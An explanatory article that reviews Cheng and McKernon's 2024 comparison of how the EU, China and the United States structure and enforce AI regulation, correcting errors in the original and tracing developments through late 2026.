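# Elliot McKernon and Deric Cheng's comparison of US, EU and Chinese AI regulation

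## The report and the rules it compares

In May 2024, the researchers Deric Cheng and Elliot McKernon compared how the European Union, China and the United States regulate artificial intelligence. The EU has one broad law, the AI Act, which covers most uses of AI and sorts them by risk. China has a series of narrower rules, each for one kind of algorithm or service, and one lead regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The United States had no general AI law. President Biden's administration relied on executive action spread across many federal agencies, and its main binding rules were controls on exports of advanced computer chips to China.

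The comparison first appeared as a forum post, "Reviewing the Structure of Current AI Regulations", from Convergence Analysis (2024), the non-profit where both authors worked. Three weeks later, Cheng and McKernon (2024) reprinted it as the first of nine sections in *2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape*. Each of the other eight sections covers the same three governments' rules on one topic, such as incident reporting or cybersecurity.

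### Authors, series and purpose

Convergence Analysis studies existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, and what governments could do to lower it. Cheng, who led its governance research, had worked in software engineering at Google and the blockchain company Alchemy. McKernon was a writer-researcher with a doctorate in mathematics, whose job was to communicate the team's results to various audiences. Neither biography in the 2024 report mentions legal training, which may explain why McKernon and Cheng use some legal terms loosely. Four colleagues edited the text. Three outside reviewers commented mainly on incident reporting and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, so the structural comparison probably had less outside scrutiny than those two topics.

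McKernon's author page on LessWrong, a forum where much discussion of AI safety takes place, gives the order of events. The series ran to nine posts:

| Date (2024) | Topic | First-named author |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Incident reporting | Cheng |
| 19 March | Safety evaluations | McKernon |
| 22 March | Model registries | Cheng |
| 29 March | Disclosures | McKernon |
| 4 April | Discrimination | Cheng |
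| 25 April | Cybersecurity | Cheng |
| 29 April | Open-source models | McKernon |
| 7 May | Structure of regulations | Cheng |
| 10 May | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards | McKernon |

The full report followed on 28 May, again with Cheng's name first. The structure post opens the report but was published eighth, after seven surveys of particular topics, and its general remarks about each regime presumably draw on the reading for those surveys. The post received no comments on LessWrong.

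On 14 March McKernon also published, under his name alone, "A brief review of China's AI industry and regulations". It covers the three Chinese rules that the comparison later uses, chapter by chapter, with comments from outside experts after each. McKernon presented it as a by-product of research for the larger project, and it is the closest thing to working notes that either author published.

McKernon and Cheng meant the series as a primer for policymakers, researchers and anyone else who wanted an overview of the field. They expected people to consult the report by topic rather than read it through. Most sections give some background, summarize the relevant legal text from each government, and end with an analysis that includes expectations for the next one to five years. The structure section is slightly different. It begins with general arguments, such as those for and against giving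 enforcement to a single agency, and then lists the "key traits" of each government in turn.

Convergence Analysis (2024) announced the report as "first-of-its-kind". McKernon and Cheng were more careful, writing that to their knowledge nobody had yet compared these pieces of governance in detail or broken them down by topic. Comparative scholarship did already exist. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, cites nine works from 2021 to 2024, but adds that scholars had mostly studied the substance of each framework (such as which systems the EU bans) and much less the patterns that recur across jurisdictions. By that account, the short structure post addressed a question that had received little attention.

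The reprint differs from the post in small ways. Cheng and McKernon softened the post's claim that the broad wording of China's rules "allows for arbitrary enforcement" to "broad and perhaps arbitrary enforcement". To support their view that China's narrow rules were leading up to a general AI law, they also added the precedent of its internet rules of the 2000s, which they say culminated in the Cybersecurity Law of 2017.

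### Why these three governments

Cheng and McKernon chose the US, the EU and China as the most prominent and influential regulators, "with jurisdiction over nearly all leading AI labs and AI infrastructure". They acknowledged that other governments were active, and their section on safety evaluations briefly covers the United Kingdom.

The reason McKernon and Cheng give for choosing these three jurisdictions doesn't fit them all equally well. The leading vendors of high-end AI chips they name (Nvidia, AMD and Intel) are all American, as are the AI developers they mention most often. China has a large industry, which serves a home market that Western developers mostly stay out of. The case for the EU rests much more on influence. Foreign companies that want European customers have to follow European rules, and McKernon and Cheng expected the AI Act to shape practice abroad as the EU's data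 protection law, the GDPR, had done. The uneven fit is not a serious problem for a comparison of regulatory structures, which would need to include the EU anyway because it had gone furthest towards a single general law.

### Limits of the method

McKernon and Cheng warned that the report would gradually become outdated and said they planned to keep updating it. Within eight months of publication, a new president had revoked the American executive order at the centre of the comparison, and within twenty-six months the EU had amended the AI Act.

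For the Chinese rules, McKernon worked from other people's translations and had not checked their quality. He compared several translations on each point, but advised readers not to rely on his exact reading of the wording. A translation is enough to establish that a company must file its algorithm with the authorities, but it is weaker support for an argument that depends on how vague a phrase is, because the translator may have introduced some of the vagueness. McKernon also struggled to find information on how the authorities had applied the rules on synthetic content, and Cheng and McKernon report that they could not find out the content or standards of the "security assessments" that Chinese providers have to undergo.

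McKernon and Cheng describe the EU's AI Act as "formally adopted in March 2024", which was premature. According to European Sources Online, the European Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March, but the Council, where the member states' governments vote, did so only on 21 May, two weeks after the structure post. The two institutions signed the Act on 13 June, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July. The error is minor, because negotiators had reached an informal agreement in December 2023. But the Act, which McKernon and Cheng called the most comprehensive of all, was not yet binding when they wrote, while all three Chinese rules were already in effect.

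For the same reason, the 2024 report often cites article numbers from drafts of the Act. Some, such as Articles 4b, 52c, 52d and 68j, include letters that drafters added during the negotiations and the EU removed when it renumbered the text. Other numbers still exist but now cover different subjects. The duty to report serious incidents, Article 62 in the report, is Article 73 of the published Act, and the database of high-risk systems moved from Article 60 to Article 71. It is therefore easier to check the report against the law by subject than by article number.

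### The instruments and their legal form

Apart from the American chip controls, the comparison mostly covers five instruments. "Deep synthesis" in the table is the Chinese term for software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, including deepfakes.

| Instrument | Issuing body | Date of issue | Legal form and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | European Parliament and Council | 13 June 2024 | EU regulation; in force since 1 August 2024, amended in July 2026 |
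| Executive Order 14110 | President Biden | 30 October 2023 | Executive order; President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | CAC with three other agencies | 31 December 2021 | Departmental rule; in effect from 1 March 2022 |
| Provisions on deep synthesis | CAC with two ministries | 25 November 2022 | Departmental rule; in effect from 10 January 2023 |
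| Interim measures on generative AI | CAC with six other agencies | July 2023 | Departmental rule; in effect from 15 August 2023 |

Cheng and McKernon date the first Chinese rule to August 2021, which is when the CAC put out a draft for comment.

These instruments differ in who can make them, whom they can bind and how easy they are to undo. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. In the United States, passing one takes a majority in both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature, and undoing one usually takes another statute. By May 2024 Congress had passed no statute to regulate AI in general, and Cheng and McKernon attribute the American reliance on executive action largely to gridlock in Congress.

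An EU regulation is the nearest European equivalent of a statute. In American usage, by contrast, a regulation is a rule that an agency makes under powers from a statute, as with the chip export controls. In the EU, the Commission proposes a regulation, and the Parliament and the Council adopt it together. It then applies directly in every member state, whereas an EU directive needs national laws to put it into effect. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, stresses that a binding form was an unusual choice when most regulators were issuing ethics guidelines and recommendations.

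The EU's AI Act is binding, but its rules take effect in stages. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, the first prohibitions applied from February 2025, the rules for general-purpose AI models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks) from August 2025, and most other provisions from 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems will apply last, in two steps, on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Parliament's timeline dates the amendment's adoption to 29 May, but the official title, reproduced in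 the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), is dated 8 July.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It binds federal agencies, but it binds private companies only where the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president that power. Cheng and McKernon add that an order cannot allocate new money, which is up to Congress, and that a later president can easily reverse it. The next president revoked Executive Order 14110 within eight months of their report.

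The Chinese instruments are departmental rules, which central government ministries and agencies issue within their own fields. Companies have to obey them, but they rank below the statutes of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and the regulations of the State Council, its cabinet. Cheng and McKernon write that China "passed" these rules and call them "legislation", which hides the difference, since no legislature voted on them. Their form is probably one reason China makes rules quickly. The CAC and its partner agencies issued the measures on generative AI less than eight months after the release of ChatGPT, whereas the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to publication. The general AI law that Cheng and McKernon expected from China would therefore have ranked above the existing rules as well as being broader.

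### What the comparison asks

Near the start of the structure post, Cheng and McKernon list what a government must decide before it regulates AI: how to classify systems, who the rules apply to, who is legally responsible for harm, and how to weigh innovation against risk. They do not follow up on all of these questions. For example, they hardly discuss responsibility for harm once they turn to the individual regimes.

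In each case, McKernon and Cheng examine how much of AI the rules cover and whether a government wrote one law for all of it or separate rules for different uses. They also examine whether one body or many enforce the rules, and whether companies are legally obliged to comply. Finally, they look at where a government intervenes in the chain from chips to models to finished services, and what it hopes to achieve there.

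## Scope: what each regime covers and how it sorts AI

### Four ways to sort AI

Few legal duties make sense for every AI system, so a government has to decide which rules apply to which systems. Cheng and McKernon describe four ways to do this:

- By application: the rules depend on what people use a system for. A tool that helps to treat patients falls under health law, and one that filters job applications falls under discrimination law.
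- By training compute: the rules depend on the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. More compute tends to mean a more capable model, although better algorithms and data also help.
- By risk level: the rules get stricter as the likely harm to society grows.
- As a kind of algorithm: the government regulates algorithms in general, including older software such as search filters, and treats AI as one type among them.

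Sorting AI by application fits existing law well, but Cheng and McKernon say it can miss new uses that belong to no established field and works poorly for large language models, which people use in many fields at once. Legislators have often responded with separate rules for these models, as the EU did while negotiating the AI Act.

The four methods overlap, because nobody can observe a system's risk level directly and a government has to measure it by something else. Cheng and McKernon mention tests for dangerous capabilities (which the AI company Anthropic had proposed), the system's application, and its training compute. A law that sorts by risk is therefore usually sorting by one of these, and the EU's sorts mostly by application.

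### Horizontal and vertical regulation

A government also has to decide how much of AI a single rule should cover. A horizontal regulation covers all or most uses of AI, while a vertical regulation covers one application or type of AI, such as recommendation algorithms. Matt Sheehan used this distinction to contrast China's rules with the AI Act in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. McKernon quoted his definition in March 2024, two months before the structure post.

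Cheng and McKernon see the main advantage of a horizontal law as giving developers one clearly defined structure to comply with. The danger is that legislators write broad rules before they understand the field, and so hold back innovation. Vertical rules are easier to implement and enforce, and they let officials concentrate on a few problems at a time. But they may conflict with each other, and a system that spans several fields may not fit under any one rule.

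Issuing narrow rules one after another also helps officials learn as they go, according to Sheehan. CAC staff reportedly understood little of the technical detail when they first met companies to discuss their algorithms, and the companies had to use metaphors to explain it. Each new rule can also reuse tools from the last one. But companies have to keep up with a series of overlapping rules. Sheehan adds that no regulation is perfectly horizontal or vertical, and all three regimes are more mixed than the labels suggest.

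### The EU: uses first, then compute

Cheng and McKernon describe the AI Act as a horizontal law with four levels of risk:

| Level | Example | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Systems that harmfully manipulate people's behaviour | Ban |
| High | Systems that screen job applicants | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, registration |
| Limited | Chatbots | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
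| Minimal | Spam filters | Almost none |

The Act itself doesn't lay down four named levels, although the European Commission also explains it that way. Article 5 prohibits certain practices, Article 6 and two annexes define high-risk systems, and Article 50 sets transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and a few other cases. "Minimal risk" is a name for whatever these provisions leave out. The categories can also overlap. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is a high-risk system, and its provider must also meet the transparency duties.

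A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models. All providers of these models must, among other duties, document how they trained the model and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold as having systemic risk.

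The EU sorts AI by compute as well as by use. Cheng and McKernon leave the EU's compute threshold out of their structural comparison, which makes this approach look more specific to the United States than it was.

The Act exempts military systems and those built solely for scientific research, and it imposes very few requirements on most others. McKernon and Cheng therefore go too far when they write that a horizontal law like the Act forces "any AI models in existence" to comply. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* also points out that older EU laws, including those on medical devices and data protection, continue to apply alongside the Act.

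### China: three rules for three kinds of algorithm

The 2021 provisions on recommendation algorithms cover social media feeds, search filters and the software that sets delivery workers' schedules. According to Sheehan, the CAC was first concerned about who controls the news people see, and added other problems as public complaints grew. Providers must promote content in line with official values, and they may not use algorithms for excessive price discrimination. Users can switch off personalised recommendations, delete the tags a service has attached to them, and ask for an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests.

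These provisions also created the algorithm registry. Providers must file details of any algorithm that has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". An earlier rule applies these phrases to services such as forums, chat rooms and short-video apps. The filing includes a security self-assessment and describes how the provider trained and uses the algorithm.

Under the 2022 provisions on deep synthesis, providers must conspicuously label content that could mislead the public, check users' real identities, and prompt users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit. The CAC completed these provisions five days before ChatGPT's release. They already covered generated text, but officials had written them with deepfakes in mind, and the rules applied only to services provided over the internet.

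The 2023 measures on generative AI filled these gaps. They require providers to use training data that comes from lawful sources and does not infringe intellectual property, and to take steps against discrimination. An earlier draft would have required both the training data and the output to be "true and accurate", which no developer of a language model could guarantee. Sheehan describes the final version as significantly less restrictive.

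Cheng and McKernon write that the CAC has extended the registry to "all LLMs [large language models] and AI models capable of generating content". This is too broad, since the generative AI measures apply only to services for the public. A company that uses a model internally doesn't have to file it, an exemption Cheng and McKernon mention in their section on safety evaluations.

### The United States: compute thresholds

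Executive Order 14110 required developers to report certain models to the federal government, based on training compute. Cheng and McKernon write that the thresholds are in "floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s)". This is the wrong unit for models, because it measures a computer's speed and the model thresholds were totals over the whole of training. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* contains the same error. Cheng and McKernon had used the correct units seven weeks earlier, in Convergence Analysis' *AI Model Registries* (2024).

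| What the developer or owner had to report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10²⁶ operations in total |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations in total |
| A computing cluster | Theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second |

A cluster running at exactly 10²⁰ operations per second would need a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to complete 10²⁶ operations. Cheng and McKernon wrote that training GPT-4, then one of the most advanced models, took roughly 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the general threshold. They concluded that the duty would affect only the next generation of models.

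American law also sorted AI by application, because agencies applied existing statutes in their own fields. For instance, *Comparing Apples to Oranges* notes that the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had explained how hiring software could violate the Americans with Disabilities Act.

### Two systems under three regimes

Two hypothetical systems show how much a system's classification depends on the choice of criterion. The first is a public chatbot, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which employers also use to screen job applicants. The second is a model of protein sequences, trained with 5 × 10²³ operations, which its developer doesn't offer to the public. Suppose each of the three regimes applies as originally adopted.

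In the EU, the chatbot's provider has to notify the Commission under Article 52 of the Act because the underlying model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Anyone who supplies the chatbot as a hiring tool also has to register it in the EU's database of high-risk systems. In China, the provider has to file the algorithm and undergo a security assessment because the chatbot generates content for the public, regardless of the amount of compute. Using it for hiring probably wouldn't require another filing, as none of the three rules singles out recruitment.

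In the United States, the developer has no duty to report the model, because 3 × 10²⁵ is below the reporting threshold of 10²⁶. It probably wouldn't have to report its computers either, because a cluster with a tenth of the reportable capacity could train the model in about three months if the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed. An employer that used the chatbot would still have to obey discrimination law, but no federal AI register would list the chatbot.

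The results for the protein model are almost the reverse. Its developer must report it in the US because it is above the threshold for biological data. It is far below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and is probably too specialised to count as general-purpose there, and it isn't a high-risk system unless somebody uses it for one of the listed purposes. The Chinese rules don't cover it because the public has no access to it.

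| | Public chatbot | Chatbot as a hiring tool | Protein model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notification to the Commission | Entry in the high-risk database | None |
| China | Filing in the algorithm registry, security assessment | Probably nothing further | None |
| United States | None | None | Report to the federal government |

Convergence Analysis treats the Chinese registry, the EU database and the American reports as three versions of a "model registry", but they collect different information at different times. Chinese providers file within ten days of launch, although Cheng and McKernon define registries as typically requiring submission before release. The public can see a limited version of each filing, and some companies have had to file more than five times for a single app. The EU's database holds basic information, and Cheng and McKernon expected it to serve mainly as a contact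 directory. In the US, developers had to start reporting while a model was still in training. They had to report their plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of tests in which people tried to provoke dangerous behaviour.

The closest European equivalent of the American reports is the notification duty for models with systemic risk, not the database of high-risk systems. Cheng and McKernon compare the reports only with the database, and so conclude that the United States, unlike the EU, focuses on a model's computing power rather than its uses. The two governments look more alike once the notification duty is included, because both wanted to know about the models trained with the most computing power. The EU's computing threshold was ten times lower.

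### The Chinese AI law that hasn't arrived

Cheng and McKernon expected China's CAC to keep extending the registry to more kinds of algorithm. They also expected a comprehensive Chinese AI law that would bring the separate rules together, though not before late 2024.

As of early December 2026, China has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November that the country would speed up work on comprehensive AI legislation but still had no single national law on AI. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ended its session two days later. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists the laws it adopted, which cover subjects such as corruption, water and the Antarctic. The committee did ratify an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

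Official statements over the year were encouraging but vague. In March the legislature planned only "further research" on AI legislation, according to China Daily's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026). In May the State Council committed to speeding up a comprehensive AI law, as MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports. But the bills named in Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), a summary of that year's plans, don't include such a law. A growing number of court disputes has also led to more calls for a general framework, according to Zhang's *Surge in AI-related court cases* (2026).

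Readers would have taken "not before late 2024" as a rough date, and there was little basis for one, though strictly speaking it hasn't turned out false. Sheehan reports that the State Council's June 2023 plan was to begin preparing a draft, and he expected a law only "in the years ahead". The precedent of China's internet rules, which Cheng and McKernon cite, also suggests a longer wait.

The direction they predicted may still be right. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), the legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin defend targeted rules now and a comprehensive law "once the necessary conditions are in place". They argue that a general law written too early would be too vague, because AI's risks vary so much from one use to another.

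China has continued to issue narrow rules. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. In August 2026, the legislature took up a draft road safety law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the manufacturer or importer would have to deal with any traffic violation that occurs while the car is driving itself.

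The most distinctive new rule concerns AI companions, chatbots that simulate a friend or partner. *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) describes the measures, which the CAC and four other agencies issued in April 2026. Providers may not induce emotional dependence or offer virtual partners to minors, and they must remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use. If a user seems at risk of suicide, the provider must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact. On 15 July, the day the measures took effect, Alibaba closed the companion service in its Qianwen app, and ByteDance gave users of its Doubao app three months to move their data elsewhere.

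These measures only partly support the forecast about the registry. Companion providers need a security assessment when they launch a service, make major technical changes, or reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The CAC has therefore extended its checks to a new type of service. But companion apps run on language models, which public providers already had to file under the 2023 measures, so the new checks aren't clear evidence that the registry now covers more kinds of algorithm. Zhi and Dai expect registration to last and suggest moving it into higher-ranking law.

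### How useful the contrast is

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* agrees with Cheng and McKernon that the EU leans towards horizontal regulation, but it calls the American approach vertical and places China in between. The disagreement is partly about what "vertical" means. Cheng and McKernon call a rule vertical if it covers one kind of AI. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* mainly uses the word for governments that apply a sector's existing law, such as employment or housing law, to AI, and the United States is the clearest case of this.

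The taxonomy places China in the middle because the CAC issues its rules under broader statutes. This reason isn't very convincing, because agencies in many countries need a statute behind their rules, and the statute doesn't determine how much of AI a rule covers. A better reason would be the breadth of the generative AI measures, which apply to a public chatbot whether people ask it for recipes or legal advice.

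The taxonomy is more helpful where it also distinguishes rules that target a technology from rules that target an application. China's generative AI measures cover one technology in nearly all its public uses, while the AI Act's list of high-risk systems covers many technologies in a limited set of uses. Cheng and McKernon say that China manages algorithms "by their domain of use", which describes the rule on companions but not the one on generative AI.

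A horizontal law can also leave gaps, as it does with AI companions. Roeingh, a trainee lawyer who was working at the EU's AI Office, argues that the AI Act barely covers them. Its ban on manipulation requires a link to significant harm, which is hard to show when dependence builds gradually. The rules on systemic risk rarely apply, because companion apps usually run on models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Requiring chatbots to disclose that they are machines adds little, because most users already know. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a narrower law, the EU KIDS Act, with safety requirements for companions and general chatbots that minors can use.

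## Enforcement: who applies the rules and how binding they are

### One enforcement body or many

Enforcement is centralised when one body implements, monitors and enforces the rules, and decentralised when several bodies each do this in their own field. Cheng and McKernon see advantages in both. A single agency can pool its money and technical staff, which would help it hire leading safety researchers and agree on one framework with language model developers. But it may impose uniform rules on very different uses of AI, because the same officials would have to understand medical privacy, deepfakes and discriminatory hiring. It may also be easier for AI companies to capture, so that it serves the industry it should supervise.

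Separate agencies already know their own fields, but each has to keep up with a fast-moving technology on a limited budget. A new problem such as deepfakes may also fall outside every agency's responsibilities. McKernon and Cheng also warn that agencies may force new technologies into old categories, as the US securities regulator did when it treated most cryptocurrency projects as unlicensed securities.

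These arguments are plausible, but the post on structure gives little evidence about which matters most. The argument about expertise also depends on funding as much as on structure. In their section on safety evaluations, Cheng and McKernon write that regulators "across the board" lack staff, money and technical knowledge, and merging several weak agencies would only partly solve that.

Whether a rule is binding is a separate question from who enforces it. A binding rule is one that private parties must legally follow, unlike guidance or an instruction to an agency. Many separate agencies can enforce binding rules, as American regulators do with discrimination law, and a single office can publish guidance that everybody is free to ignore. McKernon and Cheng treat the two questions as one when they call the American approach "decentralized, largely non-binding" and contrast it with a "centralized,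 comprehensive regulatory regime like the EU AI Act". The Act is a counterexample, because it is binding but leaves most enforcement to national authorities.

### The EU: one office and many national authorities

Cheng and McKernon describe the AI Act as "implemented by a centralized body", the AI Office within the European Commission. This is accurate for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission alone supervises. For most other rules, each member state appoints its own authorities. At least one must check AI systems on the national market, and another approves the independent bodies that assess systems before sale. Many countries divide the work further, for instance by having the financial supervisor oversee banks' AI systems. In total, the 27 member states have dozens of authorities.

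If a company builds a recruitment tool on another firm's language model and sells it to employers in Spain, the AI Office supervises the model's developer. A Spanish authority supervises the company that sells the tool and the employers that use it.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 law amending the AI Act, brought the EU closer to the structure post's description. Under the original Act, the AI Office could already supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and its underlying model. The amended Article 75 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) makes this power exclusive and extends it to companies in the same corporate group. It also puts AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines under the AI Office's supervision.

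If the seller of the recruitment tool had also built the model, the AI Office would now be the only body supervising the seller, although the Spanish authority would still supervise the employers. A national authority that suspects the seller of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will. National authorities remain responsible for some fields even when one company built both the model and the system, including critical infrastructure, AI in regulated products, and certain systems that police forces, border agencies, courts and banks use.

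The amendment also gives the AI Office strong powers to supervise these systems. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. They can make a company's promises legally binding and charge it daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until it cooperates.

The Omnibus centralised only some enforcement. It moved AI in machinery from the Act's direct high-risk requirements to the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028.

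Decentralised enforcement also helps explain why the high-risk rules are late. In the recitals of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), EU legislators blame the slow creation of national authorities as well as missing technical standards. The delay is sixteen months for listed uses such as recruitment and a year for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The structure post doesn't mention that a law that relies on 27 governments to set up authorities can stall if some of them are slow.

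Cheng and McKernon list "strict and binding requirements for high-risk AI systems" as a key trait of the EU's approach. As of December 2026, no company has to meet those requirements yet. Many systems already on the market when they take effect will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The Omnibus also weakened a duty that was already in effect, so companies that had to ensure their staff knew enough about AI now only have to take measures to support that knowledge. But it added bans, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

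### EU fines and self-assessment

The structure post gives the Act's fines as 1.5% to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but the lowest tier is 1%, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) shows. The 1.5% figure probably comes from the provisional deal of December 2023. Fines for general-purpose models have their own ceiling, which the European Commission's *Article 101* page explains.

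| Infringement | Maximum fine, whichever is higher | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of turnover | National authorities or courts |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | National authorities or courts |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | National authorities or courts |
| Duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | European Commission |

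Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office itself has been able to impose the first three kinds of fine on companies under its exclusive supervision.

All of these figures are upper limits. McKernon and Cheng write in the 2024 report that developers who fail to assess their systems face a fine of "at least €20 million", but the Act sets no minimum. They also write that the Act includes few protections for companies, but for small and medium-sized businesses the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €140,000 for a prohibited practice, while the limit for a large company would be at least €35 million. The Omnibus extended the lower limit to somewhat larger firms, except for prohibited practices.

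A more serious error concerns conformity assessment, the process by which companies show that a high-risk system meets the requirements. Cheng and McKernon write that high-risk models "must undergo a third-party 'conformity assessment'" before release, but in the previous sentence they say that developers may assess and certify their own models, so a reader can't tell which is right.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, providers assess their own high-risk systems through internal control in seven of the eight listed areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider can avoid outside assessment if it fully applies the official technical standards. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the relevant product law, which often requires an outside assessor, as with many medical devices.

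The 2024 report also states, incorrectly, that powerful general-purpose models must go through the same assessment. Their developers do have to evaluate them for systemic risk.

This error makes the EU look much stricter than it is. The provider of a recruitment tool will decide for itself whether the tool meets the requirements, and an authority may look at that decision only after the tool is on sale. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on how many inspectors the national authorities employ, and many of those authorities started work late.

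### China: discretion and who benefits from it

The CAC leads China's regulation of AI, but it issued none of the three main rules alone. The industry and police ministries signed all three. The market regulator also signed the rule on recommendation algorithms, and the state planning commission, the ministries of education and science, and the broadcasting regulator also signed the one on generative AI. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Zhang sees the final measures on generative AI as a compromise in which supporters of faster development prevailed over those who wanted strict controls. Cheng and McKernon don't say whether they regard Chinese enforcement as centralised, but it is probably best described as having one lead regulator with several partners.

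McKernon and Cheng argue that vague wording gives the CAC more control. If providers must "adhere to the correct political direction", no company can be sure in advance that it complies. The regulator decides what the phrase means when it enforces the rule, and cautious companies will block more than the rule requires.

The argument is sound, but McKernon and Cheng illustrate it with a poor example. They quote Article 5 of the generative AI measures, on content that is "positive, healthy, and uplifting", as an instruction to providers. In an earlier summary, however, McKernon describes encouraging innovative uses as something the state will do, and Zhang counts Article 5 among the provisions that favour business. The "correct political direction" passage in the deep synthesis rules is a better example because providers have to follow it.

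Discretion can also make enforcement more lenient. Zhang points out that Chinese officials answer to their superiors, so they apply ambiguous rules to suit current policy. In early 2024, with the economy weak and the United States restricting chip exports, policy favoured growth. She argues that the generative AI measures therefore do little to protect the public and mainly reassure investors, companies and officials that the state supports the industry.

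Much of her evidence comes from the text of the measures, which tell providers to respect intellectual property when they train models but leave open what counts as an infringement. An earlier draft gave providers three months to retrain a model that had produced illegal content, but the final version sets no deadline. The draft also required providers to suspend or end the service in response to a user's misconduct, whereas they can now issue a warning. The state also has a stake in the industry's success, as an investor, a supplier of data and a customer.

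Zhang's argument is more convincing for copyright or discrimination than for political content. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before launch. Zhang describes this as a licence and writes that no other country required one. She calls China's approach "bifurcated" because it controls information strictly but is otherwise friendly to industry. She also warns that the leniency may not last, because the measures are interim and the government turned abruptly against its technology companies in 2020.

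The enforcement record is a better test of these claims than the wording of the rules, but it is incomplete. In early 2024, McKernon looked for cases under the deep synthesis rules and found little beyond one in which a court ordered a face-swapping app to apologise and pay compensation. Zhang cites two interventions from 2023, both before the generative AI measures took effect. The authorities told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to ChatGPT, and Apple had to remove more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store.

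In April 2025, the CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI. That June it reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and chatbots. Some targets were services that had skipped registration, which fits Zhang's emphasis on control. Others were tools for making fake nude images, so the campaign also gave the public some protection. Alibaba closed its companion service on the day the 2026 companion rules took effect, which suggests that large companies take new rules seriously even before anyone punishes them.

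Fines probably play little part in enforcement in China. The highest fine under the 2021 provisions is 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which is trivial for a large technology company. The authorities' main power is to suspend a service or have it removed from app stores. Comparing maximum fines would therefore be misleading, because it would make China's enforcement look far weaker than the EU's.

### The United States: what the 2023 order required

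President Biden's Executive Order 14110 divided its work among many agencies, as the 2024 report's own summary shows. Most of the tasks obliged an agency to do something and left private companies free:

| Agency | Task | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | Write guidelines for testing whether a model can be provoked into dangerous behaviour | The agency; companies could ignore the guidelines |
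| Department of Energy | Build tools to test for nuclear, chemical, biological and similar threats | The agency |
| Department of Homeland Security | Study how AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction | The agency |
| Office of Management and Budget | Set risk practices for the government's own use of AI | Federal agencies |
| Department of Commerce | Require developers of the most powerful models to report to the government | Private companies |

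The other main document was the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House published in October 2022. It sets out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and the option of a human alternative. It recommends testing systems before release, which may lead to a decision not to release them. Despite its name, it isn't a bill, and nobody has to follow it. Cheng and McKernon say so clearly in the structure section, though they later call it "the bill" and describe some evaluations under it as "required".

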